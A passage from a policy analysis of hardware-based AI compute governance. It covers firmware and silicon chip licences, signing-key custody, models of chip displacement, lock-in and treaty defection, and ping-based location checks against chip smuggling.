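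The firmware must record each used licence somewhere the owner cannot rewrite, and Petrie suggests using the chip's spare one-time fuses. If the chip has 100 spare fuses and the firmware burns one per licence, they would last just under two years with weekly licences and a little over eight years with monthly ones.

Even this may be optimistic, because each licence may need more than one fuse. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* covers a similar counter in Caliptra, an industry group's open-source root of trust. Each step of the count needs its own fuse, and the specification recommends three copies of each in case one is faulty. At three fuses per licence, 100 fuses would cover 33 renewals, or under eight months of weekly licences and under three years of monthly ones.

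Restarts also use up fuses, because in Petrie's design a chip loses its unused allowance when its owner switches it off and needs a new licence to start again. A chip restarted every week would use up 100 fuses in under two years, even with monthly licences. Clerical mistakes would also be permanent. If the regulator numbered a licence 90 instead of 9, the chip would reject the next 80 or so numbers as already used. A buyer of second-hand chips would get only the unused fuses.

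Caliptra's firmware counter can safely fill up because it still blocks versions below its maximum. But if a licence counter filled up, the chip could not record another licence and would have to stop for good or use some other check.

Petrie describes another check for chips without suitable memory. At start-up the chip generates a request containing random data, the owner forwards it to the regulator, and the regulator signs it. An old reply will not match a new request, so the chip does not need to keep a record. This method uses up no fuses, and the regulator could require renewals as often as it liked. But it is more complex, and the regulator has to answer every request.

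### The off-switch in silicon

The 2025 design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, uses much the same exchange of random requests and signed replies, but repeats it thousands of times within one chip. Small circuits called security blocks sit among the computing circuits. Each controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or directing data left or right.

1. When the chip powers on, every block starts with an allowance of zero.
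2. Each block generates a 128-bit random number. A controller on the chip collects the numbers, and the owner sends them to the authorising body.
3. If the authorising body approves, it signs a separate reply for each number.
4. Each block checks its reply against a public key built into its circuitry, and increases its allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block's function stops, and calculations that depend on it go wrong.

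Petrie's design stops a chip whenever approvals stop arriving. It needs no "off" message, which might not reach a chip that is in an unknown place, offline and shielded from radio signals. He estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's area.

Security blocks improve on firmware because no single part protects the whole chip. The firmware version has one program, one meter, one record of used licences and one halting mechanism, and the limit may fail if any of them does. With security blocks, a chip produces faulty results if many blocks remain shut, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. If an attack works on any one block 99% of the time, each attempt is independent, and all 1,000 blocks must fail, the chance of success is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

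Real blocks would not be fully independent, because identical ones share any design mistake. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds in each chip, with different layouts and signature methods, including some methods that resist quantum computers. One kind would use a counter instead of a random number and need about 2,000 fuse-like bits for five years of daily licences. Another would use a large secret shared with the authorising body instead of cryptography. Each licence reveals part of the secret, so Petrie proposes monthly renewals for these blocks. A shortage of memory thus again limits how quickly the regulator can stop them.

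The main design is meant to protect 10,000 or more chips against a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. Defending against a government that openly attacks chips in its possession is a more ambitious goal.

With so many blocks, an honest owner's chip is also more likely to fail. If each block mishandled a valid licence once in a million renewals, about one chip in 1,000 would have a problem at each renewal, or 100 chips in a cluster of 100,000. Operators would need a reliable way to retry a failed renewal. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work and expects engineers to manage the risk as they do with other chip components.

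All this is still only a design on paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that if the blocks are spread out, no single sealed boundary protects them. A guarantee processor is easier to enclose but becomes a single point of failure. The paper's third option, adapting the usage counters already on chips, is the cheapest. It is also the weakest, because engineers built the counters for debugging, and firmware can reach them. The paper favours the counters for domestic rules with cooperative cloud companies, and guarantee processors for international verification.

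### What a regulator could keep

| Part | Firmware licence | Off-switch in silicon | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Owners need permission to run chips | Same, and designers must add circuits | Permission rules do; the duty on designers is new |
| Licence format | One file per chip, with a serial number | One signed reply per block | Partly |
| Issuing office | Approves owners and signs in batches | Approves owners and signs continuously | Yes, with a much larger signing system |
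| Regulator's keys | Public key in firmware | Public key fixed in the circuits | Custody rules do; easy replacement does not |
| Chip register | Chip, owner and location | Chip, owner and location | Yes |
| Meter | Firmware counts clock cycles | Each block counts its own operations | No |
| Memory | Fuses record used licences | No record needed in the main version | No |
| Halting circuit | Firmware stops the chip | Each block stops one function | No |
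| Physical protection | Whatever the chip already has | Thousands of separate checks | No |

Petrie's claim is right about the approval process, because whether a company may run its chips doesn't depend on how the chips enforce the decision. It is weaker for the licence file. The main silicon version needs a reply to each block's random number, so nobody can prepare a licence before the chip generates that number. Only the blocks with counters would work much like the 2024 file, and each would still need its own licence. The format would carry over better if the second stage used one security module or guarantee processor per chip.

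The change of format requires far more signatures. Petrie's calculation showing that random numbers would almost never repeat assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day per block. That is 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, compared with a million a week for weekly firmware licences. Officials could still review each owner only occasionally, but the signing system would have to run day and night, and a failure would eventually stop legitimate chips. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup.

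The change would most affect data centres that keep their machines off the internet. With the firmware version they could submit a list of chip numbers and load several licences at once, but the silicon version would require them to send out about 10 kilobytes per chip at every renewal, which Petrie expects to raise worries about leaks. But the software that carries these messages would not need to be especially secure, because each block treats everything outside itself as untrusted. Engineers could therefore adapt delivery software from the firmware stage.

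The register of chips would remain useful, but the regulator would need a new way to match each request to an entry. A firmware licence names the chip, whereas the random number in the main silicon version ties a reply to one block without identifying the chip. Attestation, which H100s already support, could identify the chip if designers combined it with the licensing system.

Petrie proposes several ways to get the firmware onto chips already sold. A government could compel the update if it has the power, or make it a condition of easier approval for future purchases. Manufacturers might also make warranties conditional on it. None of these would oblige a designer to put new circuits in the next chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes licensing as a "pause button" for AI development, expects new circuits to require a regulatory or treaty mandate.

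Whether early legal work brings in a silicon licence sooner depends on what would otherwise delay it. Suppose the chips take three years and the law and licensing office take two. A government that starts both now gains no time from a firmware stage, though its officials gain practice. If it would otherwise wait for the chips before writing the law, this stage could save two years. The firmware stage speeds up the chips only if designers are waiting to learn what the law will require.

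During the changeover the office would also have to run both systems. If older chips had monthly licences and newer ones daily licences, a general halt could still take a month to reach every chip.

### Early choices that could bind later chips

The choice of who holds the signing key may be the hardest to reverse. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through licensed hardware, treats the holder of that key as the governing authority. In the firmware version, the manufacturer can replace the regulator's public key with an update. The 2025 design fixes the public key in the circuits to reduce the risk of misconfiguration. If a temporary export-control office supplied that key, later chips would depend on the office's private key for as long as they ran. A treaty body could take over only by obtaining the private key, and other governments would have to trust that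 the office had kept no copy.

If someone destroyed every copy of a fixed key, the chips would stop permanently. A thief with a copy could approve any of the chips. Petrie recommends backups in several countries or regions, keys split among parties who must act together, and separate keys for different batches of chips. A government could require shared signatures from the firmware stage onwards, so that sole control by one office never became the default.

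Designers could also make keys replaceable. Caliptra's fuse map, published by CHIPS Alliance, includes fuses for cancelling manufacturers' signing keys. Intel went further with On Demand, a scheme that let customers pay to activate features built into its server processors. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an owner loads a certificate containing the authentication key, then a signed file that activates the feature. The processor can also report its usage and current licences. On Demand is a commercial precedent for licences enforced in silicon, but not an encouraging one for adoption. *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and appears to have abandoned the scheme, which customers had criticised for charging them twice.

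The unit used to measure a licence could also cause trouble. A newer chip usually does more work in each clock cycle, so a legal limit of 10^15 cycles would allow more computation with every generation. The security blocks count their own operations, and those totals would not match cycle counts either. A law could avoid these problems by stating how long a licence should last and leaving the conversion to technical rules that officials can revise.

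Early rules might also treat a complete halt as the only response to an expired licence. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip could instead lose one capability, such as fast memory transfers, or run at reduced speed. RAND's version of the licence would leave an unlicensed chip with 1 per cent of its performance. One such chip would be nearly useless, but 100,000 of them would have the combined power of 1,000 licensed chips.

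New silicon could allow finer adjustments to a chip's performance. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and colleagues simulated an NVIDIA A100 running language models and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting the associativity of the shared on-chip cache, and so its capacity, to one-eighth slowed prompt processing by 80 per cent but had almost no effect on generating replies. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly had roughly the opposite effect. They argue that a full shutdown is too blunt for uncertain threats because it also stops harmless work. They tested finished models, so their results give little guidance on slowing training. A law that said "restrict" instead of "halt" would allow either throttling or a full shutdown.

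A regulator could prepare for licences built into silicon by using random requests in the firmware stage too, if the chips can generate suitable random numbers. Owners and officials would then practise the exchange that security blocks require, and the number of spare fuses would no longer limit how often licences could expire. However, the first release would be more complicated, and the signing service would have to be dependable from the start.

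Designers would have to settle many of these questions before they had learned much from the first stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) advises organisations to approach accelerator makers while a chip's architecture is still under discussion, because customers cannot influence the plans afterwards. If firmware licences appeared after 12 months and the new chips after two to four years, the architects might have finished much of their work before anyone had completed a full year of renewals. The issuing office could still apply lessons about paperwork and false refusals, but lessons about keys, units or licence format would have to wait for another chip generation unless the architects had made those parts adjustable.

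## Models of timing, delay and defection

If the lessons of a firmware stage arrive too late for the next chip, most of the stage's value comes from covering older chips in the meantime. That value shrinks as new chips outnumber old ones, and the firmware stage could do more harm than good if it held back the second stage. A few simple models estimate these effects, but their estimates depend heavily on quantities that nobody has measured.

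### How fast new chips displace old ones

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allows 3.7 to 7.9 years for new silicon, with 1 to 4 years to change the chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips from frontier development. The design figure is a rough estimate because NVIDIA does not publish its engineering schedules. The displacement figure comes from Epoch AI's data on the computing power that each generation of NVIDIA chips has added, and a short calculation gives a similar answer.

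Suppose that the world's installed computing power for AI doubles every *D* months, that every chip sold after a launch date contains governance silicon, and that owners keep all their older chips running. The older chips then supply a fixed amount of computing power while the total keeps growing. After *t* months the total is 2^(*t*/*D*) times what it was at launch, so the older chips' share of it is

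2^(−*t*/*D*).

The share reaches 10 per cent when 2^(*t*/*D*) = 10, or *t* = *D* × log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 × *D*. That takes about 33 months if computing power doubles every ten months, and about 30 months if it doubles every nine.

Both doubling times are assumptions, and the result changes a lot with *D*. If computing power grew sixfold a year, older chips would fall to a tenth of the total in about 15 months. If it doubled only every 18 months, the same fall would take five years. Petrie and Aarne think growth may slow after 2030, because AI would otherwise use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. At a nine-month doubling time, older chips would make up about 8 per cent of the total after 2.7 years and 3 per cent after 3.9 years, the two ends of their range.

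Older chips may still pose a risk after they have fallen to a tenth of the total. They matter less for training the largest models of the time, which is what Petrie and Aarne wanted to measure. But each chip works as well as it did at launch, and as algorithms improve, an unchanged stock of them becomes more useful to someone secretly training a dangerous model. The calculation also assumes that every supplier puts the governance hardware in every new chip.

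### How much delay an early check can justify

First-stage checks could cover some of those older chips, but critics fear that they would also delay the purpose-built silicon. The displacement formula can be used to roughly compare the added coverage with the delay. All values in the example below are invented.

Under a silicon-only policy, governance silicon goes on sale at month 0, and the uncovered share after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/*D*). Under a staged policy, first-stage checks cover a share *c* of all chips without the silicon, but the silicon arrives *d* months late. Chips without it pile up for those extra months, so the uncovered share later on is

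(1 − *c*) × 2^(−(*t* − *d*)/*D*).

The staged policy gives better long-run coverage if this is smaller than 2^(−*t*/*D*). The *t* terms cancel, which leaves

*d* < *D* × log₂(1/(1 − *c*)).

If the checks cover 60 per cent of older chips and *D* is nine months, the break-even delay is 9 × log₂(2.5), or about 12 months. If a first-stage check is worth half as much as one built into silicon, because it is easier to defeat, the effective coverage is 30 per cent and the break-even delay falls to under five months.

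| Older chips covered by the checks | Break-even delay if a check is worth as much as silicon | Break-even delay if it is worth half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 40% | 6.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 60% | 11.9 months | 4.6 months |
| 80% | 20.9 months | 6.6 months |

The break-even delay is also the time that silicon alone would need to reach the coverage that the checks provide from the start. With a longer delay, the staged policy does better at first and worse later. If the checks cover 60 per cent of computing power at full value and the delay is two years, the staged policy is ahead for the first 12 months. By month 36 it leaves 16 per cent uncovered, against 6 per cent under the silicon-only policy. With a six-month delay it would leave 4 per cent.

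A government that expects the most dangerous AI systems to arrive very soon might reasonably accept the two-year delay. It might be even more willing because the formula ignores the years before month 0, when chip makers would be designing the silicon and a staged policy would already cover some chips.

A first stage could also bring the silicon forward, as the stepping-stone hypothesis predicts. If it did so by six months, it would leave 4 per cent uncovered at month 36 even if the checks themselves were useless. Checks that covered 60 per cent of older chips but delayed the silicon by six months would do about as well. So the first stage's effect on the chip makers' schedule may matter as much as the quality of the check, but is much harder to test in a laboratory.

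Averages also do not show who has the uncovered chips. Checks on 60 per cent of older chips might cover every allied cloud company but none of the distributors who divert chips, and the effective value of *c* for export control would then be near zero.

Buyers who leave permanently would do more lasting damage than a delay. If early checks drove 5 per cent of new computing power to suppliers that never add any mechanism, the uncovered share would never fall below 5 per cent, whereas under the silicon-only policy it would fall below that level after 39 months. This comparison assumes that the same buyers would have accepted governance silicon had it come without a first stage, but some of them might have left anyway.

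### Why a weak early design might persist

Economists have a theory of how a delay like *d* could arise without anyone choosing it. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985) asked why typists still used a keyboard layout from the 1870s and pointed to three conditions: typists' skills had to match the machines, costs fell as more offices used the same layout, and investment in training was hard to reverse. Manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive.

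W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, put the idea into a model. Adopters arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Each has a personal preference, and each also gains from earlier adoptions of the technology it picks. Someone who prefers B on its merits by an amount *g* will still choose A if

*r* × (*n*_A − *n*_B) > *g*,

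where *n*_A and *n*_B count the earlier adopters and *r* is the benefit from each one. Because adopters arrive in random order, a run of luck can give A a lead large enough that everyone chooses it from then on, even if B would have served them better in the long run.

Suppose a cloud company values the stronger protection of governance silicon at 10 units. Every other operator already using the firmware scheme is worth half a unit to it, through shared software, trained staff and paperwork that regulators already accept. Once the firmware scheme is more than 20 operators ahead, the company will prefer to keep it. Each month of delay adds operators to that lead, so a small delay can lead to a longer one.

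Adopters in Arthur's model act independently, whereas a government could order a handful of chip makers to switch. The chips themselves are also a weak source of lock-in because, with the doubling times assumed above, most of the installed hardware is less than a year old. As with David's typists, the slow part would be changing what people had built around the hardware, such as contracts, legal definitions, inspection routines and control of the signing keys.

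Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis criticized the theory in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They disputed the evidence that a better keyboard had lost to QWERTY, and argued that whoever owns a better technology has a reason to pay people to switch. A manufacturer of governance hardware seems to have less reason to do so, because most of the benefit goes to the public and the manufacturer could not easily charge for it.

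Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect a similar problem with the stopgap hardware that a treaty would start from. Manufacturers may have built the existing security features so tightly into their own processors that other companies could not copy them. Commercial designers also rush to release chips before their competitors, which usually weakens security testing in ways that buyers cannot easily notice.

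Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet", under which the rules on a chip can only become more permissive. The simplest version never forces an update, so owners install only the ones that benefit them. They need not fear that a later government will add surveillance, but a flaw in the original firmware could become permanent because nobody can make them install a fix.

### A deadline for better hardware

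Lock-in would do more damage if the chance to correct it expired. Samar Ansari, a researcher at the University of Chester, argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it may. After rating the paper's 20 mechanisms for feasibility, Ansari matched them to four settings, from domestic regulation to a multilateral treaty. Domestic regulation can rely largely on things that already work, such as cloud companies' billing records. Six mechanisms form the core of treaty verification, and four of those still need research:

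- counting operations on the chip;
- cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model;
- flexHEG's verifiable claims;
- off-switches in the hardware.

The exceptions are physical inspection and controls on chipmaking equipment.

Governments may lose the ability to require these mechanisms before the research is finished. They can mandate circuits in new chips only while a few companies in friendly countries make the best ones. Ansari argues that this leverage shrinks as manufacturing spreads, developers learn to train models across distant sites, and algorithms need less computing power. Using CNAS's figures, Ansari allows 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. Work that began when the paper appeared in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. The window for mandating the mechanisms closes around 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic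 scenario and around 2036 in the optimistic one. Only a fast programme would finish before the earlier date, but a slow one would still finish about two years before the later date.

The window dates are scenarios and do not come from a model. The feasibility ratings are Ansari's reading of the published literature, and classified or proprietary work may be further along. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives a reason to expect a longer window, since many steps in making AI chips have only one manufacturer, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59. Belfield also judged Chinese self-sufficiency to be years if not decades away.

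Even if the work is finished before the window closes, leverage has to last as long as the rules do, unless enough governments want the mechanism for themselves by the time leverage runs out. The displacement formula also works in reverse. If suppliers stopped putting the mechanism in new chips and computing power doubled every nine months, governed chips would fall to a tenth of total computing power in about 30 months.

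Ansari has mixed views on early measures. Proposals that ignore how people might defeat them could create a false sense of security and so delay stronger designs. This delay corresponds to a larger *d* in the break-even calculation. Ansari also warns that laws requiring hardware that does not yet exist would be unenforceable and damage regulators' credibility, so governments should pay for the research first.

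Yet Ansari recommends acting before the ideal treaty is in place, starting with domestic rules, then enforcement between pairs of states, then a multilateral system. Work on chip registries, customer checks and security specifications would start now. These measures build institutions without relying on a weak hardware lock. A licence that officials treated as secure before anyone had shown that it was would be the kind of early step Ansari fears, but a chip registry would not, because it is not meant to block anyone.

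### When strict controls make a rival build its own chips

The controls themselves could also close the window sooner. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that cutting off a country's access gives it a stronger economic incentive to build a separate supply chain. That would be extremely difficult, but if the country succeeded, other governments would lose much of their ability to govern AI through chips.

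Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Export controls and strategic adaptation in global supply chains*, model this as a game between the country imposing controls and its rival. As Ansari summarises the result, very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. The most effective controls fall between these extremes and keep compliance affordable for the regulated companies.

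A rival can buy chips legally, evade controls to get them, or build its own. Under lax controls evasion is cheap, so the rival evades. Under very strict controls it can no longer buy legally and evasion becomes costly, so its best remaining option is to build a domestic industry, even though that is expensive. Under moderate controls, buying legally can be cheaper than evading or building.

In *A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021), a sanction on a choke point, a stage of production that few companies control, encourages less productive firms to enter the market. Unless nearly all existing and new firms cooperate, the sanction fails in the long term, helping foreign firms and harming domestic ones.

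*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, by contrast, presents a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. In this model, the United States uses its current lead in semiconductors to force difficult tradeoffs on China. The two models are compatible if the sanction hurts at first and new suppliers appear later. A government would then have to judge how long the initial harm lasts.

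None of these results is about checks inside chips, and a check could push a country either towards building its own chips or away from it. If officials had planned to ban a sale and a location check persuades them to allow it, the check loosens the controls, and the buyer has less reason to build its own chips. If the buyer could already purchase ordinary chips freely, a new operating licence tightens the controls. The buyer may also fear a remote switch-off even if it has never been refused a licence, and a simple measure of strictness would not capture that fear. Burga's plan does some of both, since it cuts the allowance for ordinary chips and keeps the old allowance for certified ones.

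American policy also doesn't stay at a single level of strictness. Export controls now burden the same companies that the country relies on for its technological lead, as an article in Lawfare argues, and the law swings between strict and lax because hurting them too much is politically difficult. The swings have allowed China to stockpile equipment lawfully. Such a policy may give a rival reason to build its own chips during strict periods and the means to stock up during lax ones.

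### Whether a state would break an agreement

Under a treaty, a first-stage check has to convince each side that cheating would not benefit it. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model in which two powers have agreed to limit AI development, and each decides whether to comply or cheat in secret. If one side discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the limits too, and an unrestricted race begins.

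The model has four quantities:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side.
- *W* is the value of winning a race without catastrophe, relative to keeping the agreement.
- *P* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
- *q* is the probability that the first side to cheat wins the race.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The side that cheats first can therefore expect *W* × (1 − *P*) × *q*, and the agreement is stable when

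*W* × (1 − *P*) × *q* < 1.

This makes the situation a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other cooperates.

If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cheating is not worthwhile even for a side that is certain to win. Setting *q* = 1 in the inequality gives the condition *P* > 1 − 1/*W*. (Aarne and Petrie print it as *P* > 1/*W*, which does not follow from their inequality and gives the same threshold only when *W* = 2.) When *P* is below 1 − 1/*W*, the agreement is stable only if *q* < 1/(*W* × (1 − *P*)).

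In their main example, *W* is 1.5 and *P* is 10 per cent, so the limit on *q* is 1/(1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74. A government would need to be about 74 per cent sure of winning before cheating looked worthwhile. The table gives the limit on *q* for other values.

| Value of winning (*W*) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 33% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
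| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |

Aarne and Petrie defend a *P* of at least 10 per cent partly with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race than this overall figure. Their choice of *W* is harder to support. It assumes that governments gain relatively little from dominance, but a government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put *W* between 2 and 10. At *W* = 3 and a 10 per cent risk, even a 50 per cent chance of winning would make a race attractive, and no realistic speed of detection would preserve the agreement.

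Checks affect *q* in the model. If they reveal cheating quickly, the other side can respond before it falls far behind, and *q* stays near one half. Aarne and Petrie distinguish checks that only verify compliance from checks that enforce it. Under an agreement that is only verified, both sides keep unrestricted chips and can react at once, so a cheater gains little. If the agreement collapses, though, both can immediately use large stocks of chips for work the rules had forbidden. If the chips themselves enforce the agreement, cheating is harder, but a state that finds a way around the rules gains more because its rival's chips are still restricted. The worst case is a software or firmware flaw that lets one side quickly remove the restrictions on a large number of chips.

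Suppose that early verification holds *q* to 0.55. With *W* at 1.5 and a 10 per cent risk, cheating is worth 0.74, and the agreement holds. If a flaw in firmware enforcement raised *q* to 0.8, cheating would be worth 1.08, and the agreement would fail. These values of *q* are guesses, but fast, wide-reaching flaws are most plausible in firmware. Between rivals, the model therefore supports using early checks to gather evidence and leaving enforcement until the hardware is stronger.

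The same inequality applies to the decision to sign. A country that is well ahead already has a high *q* without an agreement. Aarne and Petrie find that a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join, for some plausible values of *W* and *P*, and that the weaker side could offer concessions to make joining more attractive. They also think an agreement could survive the discovery of a flaw or a small violation if nobody had gained a large advantage, perhaps if the violator accepted more intrusive inspections for a time. But the discovery of one secret data centre would raise the suspicion that there were others.

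The model's weakest assumption is that defeat is as bad as catastrophe. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than see everyone destroyed, and Aarne and Petrie accept that this makes cheating more tempting. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on *q* in their main example would fall from 74 to about 68 per cent. The model also treats any violation as total, although real violations range from a refused inspection to a hidden training run.

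The model also leaves out upgrades, which matter in a staged plan. Suppose a state has secretly found a way around the early check and knows that stronger hardware will replace that check on a fixed date. It may be most tempted to cheat just before then, because it would lose the opportunity by waiting. A gradual changeover would soften that deadline, because the older chips would stay in use for years.

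## Tests of the checks that could be deployed first

The models in the previous section depend on quantities such as the share of older chips that an early check covers and the chance that it exposes a cheat. Trials could measure these quantities. Most of the published work on first-stage checks concerns the location check, and both supporters and critics have made stronger claims about it than the measurements support. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports a bill to require location verification, describes location verification as proven technology. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a May 2025 essay in Tech Policy Press, dismissed real-time tracking as "simply not feasible at scale".

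### How a location check works

GPS looks like the obvious tool, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives two reasons against it. Its signals are too easy to fake, and they often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. The alternative is to time a ping, a short message that asks for an immediate reply. Brass and Aarne proposed this for AI chips in 2024, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They concluded that a version using only software was feasible and fairly cheap. It works like this:

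1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a key stored inside it and sends the reply back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip that answered.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance and draws a circle of that radius around itself.
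5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. A reply that takes *t* milliseconds therefore puts the chip within

*r* = ½ × *t* × 200 km

of the landmark. A round trip of 10 milliseconds gives 1,000 km.

Real replies take longer than this ideal because cables seldom run straight and equipment along the route adds delays. The extra time makes the circle larger, so the result is only a maximum distance. A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one proves little, since a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer might be 4,000 km away or in the next street on a poor connection.

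The required reply time depends on how far the landmark is from the area to be ruled out. Singapore is more than 2,000 km from the Chinese mainland, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark within 15 milliseconds cannot be on the mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need an answer in less than about 1.4 milliseconds. In its call for research proposals on these mechanisms, Longview Philanthropy asked for accuracy of roughly 100 to 500 km, which corresponds to round trips of 1 to 5 milliseconds. Any accuracy in that range would be enough for Singapore, but Hanoi would need accuracy near 100 km.

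### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough comparison of ways to locate chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published it in September 2026. The paper evaluates each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

The following month, Feldgoise described the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Emily Tavenner. The researchers looked at physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation included GPS, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based checks. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

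To choose between those two methods, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. This result is fairly robust because it holds over so many combinations of assumptions, but it is still a calculation about smuggling, which nobody can observe directly. Tavenner cites one estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise warns that people making such estimates start from the cases that came to light and have to guess at the rest.

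CSET therefore prefers a centralised ping-based system, with physical inspections to investigate its leads. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the system to point investigators to chips outside their intended locations and make smugglers spend money on getting around it. Feldgoise says the added cost could deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know how much.

The report is more cautious about ping-based checks than most of their supporters are. It says the checks have significant shortcomings that reduce their net value and have received too little attention. One limit is accuracy, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's figure as about 20 miles (32 km) at best. By the formula above, a radius that small requires a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, which is possible only close to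 a landmark.

Some of CSET's recommendations concern who should run the system. An AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. CSET wants one body to know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several sales, and to be responsible for reporting any chip that is somewhere else. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that a BIS-certified third party own the system's servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

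CSET also suggests letting each company choose its own method at first, so that industry could develop and test several. After a testing period, BIS could require whichever worked best or leave the choice open. This lowers the risk of lock-in, because BIS would not fix a design before testing could reveal its failures. The choice would be narrow, though, since Feldgoise says companies should be free to use any method that meets all four criteria, and only two currently do. A company that had paid for one system would also have a reason to argue for keeping it when the testing period ended.

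### Methods that could be ready in a year

IAPS published its own survey, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), in August 2026 and reissued it in September. Avellar and Grunewald list ten methods that they think governments and companies could put into practice in about a year. Six locate chips, two check who the buyer is, and two check what the buyer does with the chips.

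| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
| Video walkthroughs that an auditor directs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
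| Requests to return randomly chosen chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location checks | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Stricter checks on customers' identity | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those identity checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
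| Audits of the capacity that cloud companies rent out | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

"Novel" means that nobody yet uses the method to verify export controls, so the high ratings in those rows are forecasts.

The delay-based check, also called the ping-based method, would need a firmware update. The manufacturer would give each chip a unique secret key, store it in secure hardware, and add a limited interface for answering landmark servers. It would also have to write or update the software that communicates with those servers. BIS could then periodically ask exporters or users to have their chips contact the nearest landmark. Avellar and Grunewald, using figures from Brass and Aarne, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 GPUs, the network would cost $25 to $125 per GPU each year,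 less than half a per cent of the purchase price of a $30,000 H100. The estimate excludes the cost of investigators to follow up alarms.

The two groups disagree about who should operate the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald assign them to chip manufacturers such as NVIDIA and AMD, while CSET's concern about conflicts of interest applies most directly to a firm reporting on its own customers.

IAPS and CSET also disagree about having owners send chips in for inspection. Under the IAPS proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A deadline that short makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country first. If a tenth of a customer's chips were missing, 30 random requests would include at least one missing chip about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). The burden on honest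 owners looks small. A study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications found that staff already replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults. CSET nevertheless found that inspection by mail was not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald accept that embassy staff would need training to recognise a substituted chip, so part of the disagreement is over how well the staff would do this.

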